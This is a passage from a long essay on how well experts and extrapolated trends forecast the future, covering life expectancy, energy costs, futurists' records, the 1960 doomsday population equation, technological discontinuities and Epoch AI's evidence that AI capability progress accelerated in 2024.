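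*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), a study of 23 rich countries, also points to a slowdown. In the leading country, women born in each year between 1900 and 1938 lived on average about 0.46 years longer than those born a year earlier. For women born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37% to 52% slower.

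Most of these women are still alive, so the slowdown is partly an expert forecast, and such forecasts have been too low before. Andrade and colleagues checked five of their methods on women born between 1919 and 1938. One method underestimated their lifespans by 2.4 years on average. Its forecasts for women born in the next twenty years are 3.0 years below the old trend, so a repeat of its past error would explain most of that gap. The most accurate method was off by only 0.4 years, and it also forecasts a slowdown.

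This time there is also a mechanism that helps explain the slowdown. In Switzerland, often the leading country in life expectancy, just over half of the slowdown comes from smaller falls in deaths before the age of five, which demographers have already counted. Preventing all such deaths adds roughly seven years to average life expectancy if 10% of children die that young, but less than half a year if only 0.5% do. Rich countries have nearly used up this source of progress, so further gains have to come mostly from older people. That is a good reason to expect life expectancy to grow more slowly, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

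### Energy costs

Governments planning for climate change often ask specialists what a technology will cost in ten or twenty years. Meng and colleagues compared such estimates for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019 (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, 2021). They also tested simple models that extrapolated past cost reductions, based either on time or on growth in total production.

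The models' central forecasts were closer to the real cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre involved in the work. The models' 90% ranges also contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, so the experts were overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that many other reviews of technology forecasts found the same overconfidence.

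Experts and models both overestimated what five of the six technologies would cost by 2019. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market changes probably sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. The researchers also warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. When a new technology has no cost history, there may be no data for a model, and expert opinion may be the only option.

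Averaging more opinions does little to remove a shared error. Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average forecast of n experts then has an error with a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.6, averaging ten experts' forecasts reduces the typical error to 80% of a single expert's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 77%. A large survey of one profession can therefore look much more reliable than it is, because the experts may agree widely as a result of reading the same papers and making the same assumptions.

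### Social change

In spring 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They forecast each measure month by month for the next year. Six months later, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the remaining six months. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), by the group that organised the study, compared these forecasts with those from three simple rules: use the historical average, extend a straight line, or start from the latest figure and add random changes like those in the past.

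In the first round, the scientists beat all three rules on only one of twelve measures. In the second round, they did so on five. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public to make the first-round forecasts, and the scientists clearly beat them on four measures.

Beating all three rules is a hard test because nobody knew in advance which rule would do best. When the organisers compared the scientists with the average of the three rules, the scientists did better on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. The forecasts also covered the first year of the pandemic, when the recent past was an unusually poor guide.

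Most teams started from the last few months of data and expected the following months to be similar. But many measures had jumped when the pandemic began, and they then drifted back towards normal. As a result, the first-round forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the following six, although the near future is usually easier to predict. Economists likewise expected the status quo to continue before recessions.

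About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first round those teams did no better than the public. Teams that modelled the data did better, and simpler models did better than complicated ones. Teams forecast a measure slightly more accurately if their members had published research on it. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

### Rutherford and the Wright brothers

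People who argue about new technology often cite experts who dismissed something shortly before it happened. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

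Rutherford based his claim on how physicists then transformed atoms, which was by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method. Szilard thought that each atom that split might release particles that split others, so physicists would not have to keep firing. Like Dublin, Rutherford had worked out what known methods could do and treated that as the limit of what was possible.

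Wilbur Wright wrongly predicted the outcome of his own work. By his own account, he told his brother Orville in 1901, after a discouraging season of glider tests, that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. Wright told the story to an audience in Paris in 1908 and said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since.

These stories show that people at the front of a field can fail to see a breakthrough coming, even when they will make it themselves within two years, but not how often this happens. Suppose experts predict 1,000 times that something won't happen within twenty years, and 95% of the predictions are right. The 50 mistakes would be enough to fill a book of famous blunders, and nobody would bother to publish the 950 correct predictions. We know about Wright's remark only because he went on to fly. If the brothers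 had given up in 1901, his opinion would have seemed reasonable.

People quote overly optimistic predictions less often in these arguments, but they are easy to find. In 1960 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories extracting metals from the sea with cheap fusion power, perhaps before the end of the century. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, suggests that respectable opinion usually underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge this much better but expect advances too soon. The post presents this as an impression from reading many old predictions and gives no count.

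### Scoring the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker that funded Davidson's report, commissioned the research group Arb to score old predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking how well they had predicted. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out their fiction, so it wasn't scoring them on the work that had made them famous.

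The table comes from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) and covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" predictions are those that Arb thought went beyond the trends of the time.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
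| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad.

Arb left 69 ambiguous predictions out of these percentages. Counting them all as wrong would lower the combined success rate from 44% to 37%. The difficulty ratings are also subjective. In 1964 Clarke correctly predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult and later lowered the rating, a change Karnofsky disagreed with.

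Other scorings that Karnofsky cites gave broadly similar results. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. In *Futurist predictions*, he took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for the methods that had worked. According to an EA Forum summary, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that the record was quite bad overall and took it as evidence against current efforts to improve the far future by predicting it. He thought people who applied a few big ideas to every subject did especially badly, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs.

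Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they studied different kinds of people. Karnofsky's three writers were famous for their stories, while Luu's futurists were famous for their predictions, and bold predictions attract more attention than careful ones. Old predictions are also often vague, so one scorer can reasonably mark a prediction right that another marks wrong.

They also had different standards for a good record. A 45% success rate is impressive if each prediction seemed at the time to have a 5% chance of coming true, but useless if each seemed to have a 50% chance. Nobody recorded those chances, and Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark and had to judge how surprising the predictions were.

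Karnofsky also needed less accuracy from the futurists than Luu did. He was answering people who think nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, and he wanted to show that a carefully argued scenario of transformative AI deserves attention. A success rate of 40% or 50% on difficult questions is enough for that, but not for a plan that depends on several predictions all coming true. If a plan needs five independent predictions to be right, and each has a 45% chance, the chance that all five are right is 0.45⁵, or about 2%.

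## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that its causes will persist. The forecaster also has to choose what to measure, how much of the past to use and which curve to fit. Very different curves can fit a short record almost equally well.

Suppose a quantity was 100 in 2000 and 125 in 2010. If t is the number of years since 2000, all three of these curves pass through both points:

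- Linear: 100 + 2.5t, which adds the same amount every year.
- Exponential: 100 × 1.25^(t/10), which adds the same percentage every year, about 2.3%.
- Hyperbolic: 5,000/(50 − t), which grows by a higher percentage the larger it gets.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 112.5 | 111.8 | 111.1 |
| 2010 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2020 | 150 | 156 | 167 |
| 2030 | 175 | 195 | 250 |
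| 2040 | 200 | 244 | 500 |
| 2049 | 223 | 298 | 5,000 |

In 2005 the curves are within about 1% of each other, so ordinary measurement error could make it impossible to tell which one is right. By 2020 the highest is 11% above the lowest, and by 2040 it is two and a half times as high as the lowest. In 2050 the hyperbola reaches infinity.

The scale of a graph can hide the choice of curve. An exponential curve looks straight on a logarithmic scale, and a hyperbola looks straight if we plot 1 divided by the quantity. People who try different scales until the points line up have chosen a curve, even if they then only extend a straight line.

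### Simple methods in competition

Forecasting competitions have tested extrapolation on thousands of real series. The organisers hold back the last part of each series, and competitors forecast it from the rest. The best-known competitions followed a 1979 study by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which found that simple statistical methods were at least as accurate as complicated ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2019) describes how surprising and contested this finding was.

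Makridakis's first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series, mostly sales and economic data. According to MOFC's *M1 competition*, complex methods had no reliable advantage over simple ones, and averaging several methods worked better than the individual methods did on average. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that simple methods did at least as well as neural networks in the third competition, M3, published in 2000.

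One common simple method, named after Charles Holt, estimates the current level and slope of a series, giving more weight to recent data, and extends the slope as a straight line. Such lines often overshot in the 1982 competition. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified the method so that the slope fades. Their forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × slope

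where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the level is 100, the slope is 10 per year and φ is 0.9. The forecast is 109 for next year and 159 for ten years ahead, when a straight line would give 200. However far ahead we look, it never passes 190.

On the 1,001 series, damping reduced the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. It made little difference one period ahead (8.3% instead of 8.7%) but a larger one at eighteen (21.7% instead of 24.8%). The median error hardly changed, falling from 8.8% to 8.4%, so damping seems to have helped mainly by preventing some very large errors.

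Gardner and McKenzie's method estimates from the data how much to damp each trend. In a subset of 111 series, it damped over 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones, which had erratic trends, but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had strong trends. A rival system that damped every series made some extremely large errors. Assuming that every trend will fade can therefore reduce accuracy as much as assuming that none will.

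In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) later fitted the method to the 3,003 series from M3. It damped the trend in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. They also suggested interpreting φ as the chance that the current trend survives each period. A trend with a 90% chance of surviving each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, so its expected contribution shrinks the further ahead the forecast goes, even if the trend is strong now.

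More complex methods have since caught up. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) concludes that the fourth and fifth competitions, M4 and M5, reversed the old finding. One reason was cross-learning, in which a model learns from many series at once. Some complex methods still did poorly. In M4, six entries that relied entirely on machine learning all did worse than a plain average of three smoothing methods, according to *The M4 Competition* (2018). The two most accurate M4 methods also gave 95% ranges that were about the right width. University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the organisers knew of no earlier method that had managed this, and that methods usually understated the uncertainty considerably.

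Most of these forecasts were for the near future. The longest in 1982 were six years ahead for yearly data and eighteen months ahead for monthly data. Gardner and McKenzie doubted that any method of this kind was useful beyond about twelve periods.

### Fifty-three technologies

Technology costs allow a longer test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost follows a random walk with drift:

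log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative when the cost is falling. Each shock has a permanent effect, so if a shortage pushes the cost 20% above its old trend line, the forecast starts from the higher cost and doesn't return to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes, multiplied by τ, and added the result to the current log cost. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

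K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the sum in brackets is 60 with ten years of changes and 32 with 33 years. A longer record cannot bring it below 20, because more data only reduces the second term.

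K also has to be estimated, which makes the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K, larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.07 when m is 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each using just five yearly changes. The errors grew with how far ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

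They attributed the difference to shocks that are not independent, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They added a parameter θ for this link, which changes the variance to

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every forecast distance, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it gave the best match. Estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, so the higher figure may also reflect something else, such as lasting changes in the trends.

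Their worked example was the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. The year 2030 was 17 years away, so the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt.

The variance is 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03. Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale mean multiplying or dividing by e^2.07, or about 7.9, so the 95% range is $0.02 to $1.18. The table applies the same formula to two earlier years.

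| Year | Central forecast, per watt (2013 dollars) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond could therefore be fairly confident that solar module prices would fall, with only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They could be much less confident about whether the price would halve or fall by nine tenths.

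The formula may also understate the uncertainty for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to select products whose costs had clearly fallen, but someone forecasting partway through wouldn't have known which products would qualify. They left out 13 products, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their forecasts more than eleven years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

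Fast progress was harder to forecast than slow progress. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year and milk costs by about 2%, but the yearly shocks to transistor costs were twelve times as large as those to milk costs.

Adding a cause to the model has not improved forecasts much so far. Wright's law ties a product's cost to the total amount ever produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. In tests reported in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), it was only slightly more accurate than a plain trend over time, and the two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction. Such similar errors make sense because the two methods give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate.

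### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* calculating that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, but they got the year by fitting a curve to 24 estimates of world population over almost two thousand years.

Population grows exponentially if each person adds to it at a constant rate. Biologists usually expect the rate to fall as animals crowd together and compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can master its environment better and grow faster. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, N:

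yearly increase in N = N²/C

where C is a constant. It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. The 1960 paper allowed for a slightly different power and arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%, and the paper gave the date of doomsday a margin of 5.5 years either way.

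| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

In the years shown up to 2000, the formula was off by at most about 12%. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographic projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), although mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

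Accounts differ slightly on when the population fell behind the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern dates this to around 1993 in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), but Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994.

The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, when the formula implied only 1.6%. The population then grew from 4 billion in 1974 to 5 billion in 1987, or about 1.7% a year, while the formula implied 2.1%. The earlier fast growth had put the population so far above the curve that it stayed there for years after growth became too slow to match the formula. Someone watching growth rates could have noticed the problem by the 1980s, when the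 totals still seemed to support the formula.

The birth rate was the cause that changed. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the economic demographer Dean Spears explains that the population had grown mainly because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. Contraception, women's education and the move to cities also reduced births. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

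Spears says demographers at the time had no reason to expect such fast growth to continue. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen agrees that the forecast was wrong, but told Popular Science that nobody in 1960 knew the peak in growth was so close. According to the 1960 paper, halving the birth rate would stop the growth, but society would have to organise the reduction, which would be very difficult. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies some governments adopted.

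### Why the fit was misleading

The margin of 5.5 years measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the formula was right. Even among similar formulas, the data did not determine the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes a later study that tried doomsdays in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found that all three fit with small changes in the power. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a doomsday around 2100.

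The 1960 paper also made its extrapolation look short by pointing out that reaching doomsday meant extending almost two thousand years of data by only 4%, or 68 years. But over those 68 years the forecast population rose from under 3 billion to infinity, far outside anything in the data. A forecaster should check how far a forecast goes beyond past levels as well as past dates.

The paper also made an argument that resembled a hindcast. It calculated that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The predicted dates moved closer to 2026 as the data became more recent, but 2026 was itself a forecast, whereas Farmer and Lafond compared their hindcasts with actual costs.

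Two thousand years of data contained no period in which most children survived and most couples could choose how many to have. More estimates from the same centuries would have made the fit more precise but would not have shown how population would behave under those conditions. The forecasting competitions produced a similar result on a smaller scale. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods* that the models that fitted past data best did not necessarily forecast best.

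The long record was also less uniform than it seemed. Yakovenko refitted the population data back to 10,000 BCE and found that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700, when growth became roughly four times faster. He links that change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. After 2000 the data no longer fit the hyperbola, so he replaced it with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then declines.

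That curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but it has the same weakness. The population is already about 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science, though part of the gap between that figure and the curve may be due to Yakovenko's use of a series with slightly lower totals. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Its projection could be wrong too, but critics can say which birth or death rates they dispute.

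Splitting a trend into its causes in this way can show which causes are running out. In 1960 a demographer could have asked how much further child deaths could fall and what parents would do when they did. The answers would have given good reason to doubt the curve, though not a date for the peak.

Farmer and Lafond didn't model the causes of falling costs either, but they could use dozens of other technologies to estimate how far such forecasts usually miss, including when trends change. In effect, they used a reference class of trends to set the width of their ranges. Von Foerster and his colleagues had only one world population, and their margin of error came entirely from the curve they had fitted to it.

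## How often do long trends break, and can a break be recognised early?

Forecasters can also use a reference class of trends to study breaks, by collecting long trends and counting how many of them broke.

Suppose a quantity has risen by 2 a year for decades and now stands at 100. If it leaps to 150 next year and then goes back to rising by 2 a year, the trend has jumped. If it starts rising by 4 a year, its slope has changed, and if it never gets past 110, it has reached a ceiling. The jump is obvious within a year. The change of slope is much harder to spot, because after one year the quantity is at 104 instead of 102, a difference that measurement error could easily produce. A ceiling may be undetectable until growth begins to slow.

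*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a trend that broke in all of these ways. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, and over roughly a century Egyptian builders raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

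### Counting jumps

Grace was reporting on a project by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether AI might advance suddenly. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the progress came 95 years early.

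They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years and large if it was worth at least a hundred. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A big departure from a short or erratic record didn't count as robust.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 88 | 20 |
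| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Substantial and robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends.

| Event | Trend | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
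| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
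| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, large and robust jumps account for 14% of the progress in a trend. Some were also followed by a lasting change in the rate of progress. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

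AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied. That share probably overstates the chance of a jump in a new trend, because the researchers looked for inventions already thought of as sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and so were more likely to include trends with jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. This bound is rough because the data for some trends cover only a short period and may miss jumps outside it.

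The counts also depend on what people choose to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a fairer sample, so he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about sudden progress. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity and that 12 of those (24% of the list) were big. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' upper bound of 32%.

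Sempere's yearly rate, however, was higher. AI Impacts found about 0.002 large, robust jumps a year in trends that had at least one. Many of those years come from ancient and medieval times, when technology changed slowly and few people kept records. Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when work on the technology began if that was later. The technologies with a big discontinuity then took 88 years on average to reach it, or about 1% a year. This rate covers only technologies that did jump, so a forecaster who doesn't know whether a technology will ever jump should use a much lower one.

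A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and had found discontinuities in only three. Sempere thought three in eight was close enough to his guess of a third. The researcher also pointed out that some of his categories, such as robotics, were very broad. A broad field contains many trends, so it can easily include one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere thought the test for robustness was too strict, since it excluded the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

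Another critic thought the exercise was close to useless, because anyone with enough hindsight can find some measure that rose smoothly. By this argument, a better question is whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs had no chance to see this happen. I think this is a fair warning about what we can learn from smooth trends, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how often a particular measure will jump.

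### Where jumps come from

Over about a thousand years, the power of chemical explosives doubled twice, from about half that of the same weight of TNT to about twice. Grace gives a figure of around 4,500 times for one of the nuclear bombs of 1945, which amounts to about eleven more doublings at once. The jump came from a new physical principle, because splitting an atomic nucleus releases far more energy than rearranging the atoms in a molecule.

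No one could have predicted the jump to atomic bombs from the record of chemical explosives. The warning came from physics, where researchers had known since 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The United States also spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The first bombs may not have delivered more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives.

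The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a different kind of surprise, because the technology behind it had been improving steadily. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that liners averaged only in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been just six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes reached that range only after sixteen years of getting faster, so the first flight across added all of that extra speed to the Atlantic record at once.

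A forecaster who followed the range of aeroplanes as well as Atlantic crossings could have seen the jump coming, though perhaps not the year. The record of crossings alone would have given no warning. For any trend, it therefore helps to ask whether a rival technology is improving quickly but can't yet compete because of some other limit.

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The best reason Grace could find for its size was that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea. AI Impacts had no long record of size for all ships, so it used British warships instead. The *Great Eastern* came about 400 years earlier than a linear or exponential trend in their size would predict.

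But those warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola fits them better. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early rather than centuries early, and the other jumps in warship size that AI Impacts found disappear too.

The better fit doesn't make the hyperbola a better forecast. Like the 1960 population formula, it goes to infinity on a definite date, in the late 1860s. That was only about 11 to 13 years after the *Great Eastern*, so a ship launched at that time could not have been much further ahead of this curve, whatever its size. In reality, shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build anything larger. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph.

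### The faster rise in AI from 2024

AI Impacts found that none of its AI trends had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had none when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

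AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is a demanding standard in a field that moves as fast as AI. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant considered a secret project with ten thousand times the budget of the largest AI projects of the time. Computing power for the largest AI systems was growing so quickly that such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI progress can therefore change a great deal without meeting the threshold.

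The change in 2024 was of this kind. It is hard to see on any single benchmark, because a test can't tell two models apart if both score close to 0% or both score close to 100%, and models soon outgrow each test. Epoch AI, working with researchers from Google DeepMind, got round this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, on which each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them, which in its usual form is

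score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the results together gives each model a single number, even if no two models took the same set of tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI then fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The line fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. Before that date the record rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). By November 2025 the fitted line was 11 or 12 points above the old trend, equal to about 1.4 years of progress at the old pace.

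A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two extra parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore used tests that penalise extra parameters. One test favoured the bend by a factor of 5.7, so someone who started with even odds should end up about 85% confident in it (5.7/6.7). This is good but not overwhelming evidence. Epoch AI also didn't consider that progress might have sped up smoothly, with no bend.

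Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI capability. To see which would have forecast best, the researchers started with the early data, added one model at a time, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

Three of the measures showed an acceleration: the index itself, a similar index for mathematics, and the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The most accurate method on these measures was to fit one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. The break in 2024 therefore seems to have been both a jump and a change of slope. Several other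 accelerating curves did almost as well, though, so the data don't establish how fast future progress will be.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. AI companies haven't concentrated on training for such conditions, which may explain why progress there didn't speed up. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

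The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on millions of problems. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

### How soon could anyone have known?

In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. The real break took much longer to establish. The first hint came about eleven months after the break from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures their time horizons. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warned that the trend since 2024 might predict the future better than the longer-term trend. Epoch AI's own analysis used models released up to December 2025, twenty months after the break.

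The delay was partly because Epoch AI hadn't built its index yet, but the real data are also noisier than a simulation with one clean break. Three months after April 2024, the old and new trend lines were less than 2 points apart, while Epoch AI's range for a single leading model often extends 3 points or more either way. After a year the gap was 7 points, which is much easier to see. Even with all the data to the end of 2025, the 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

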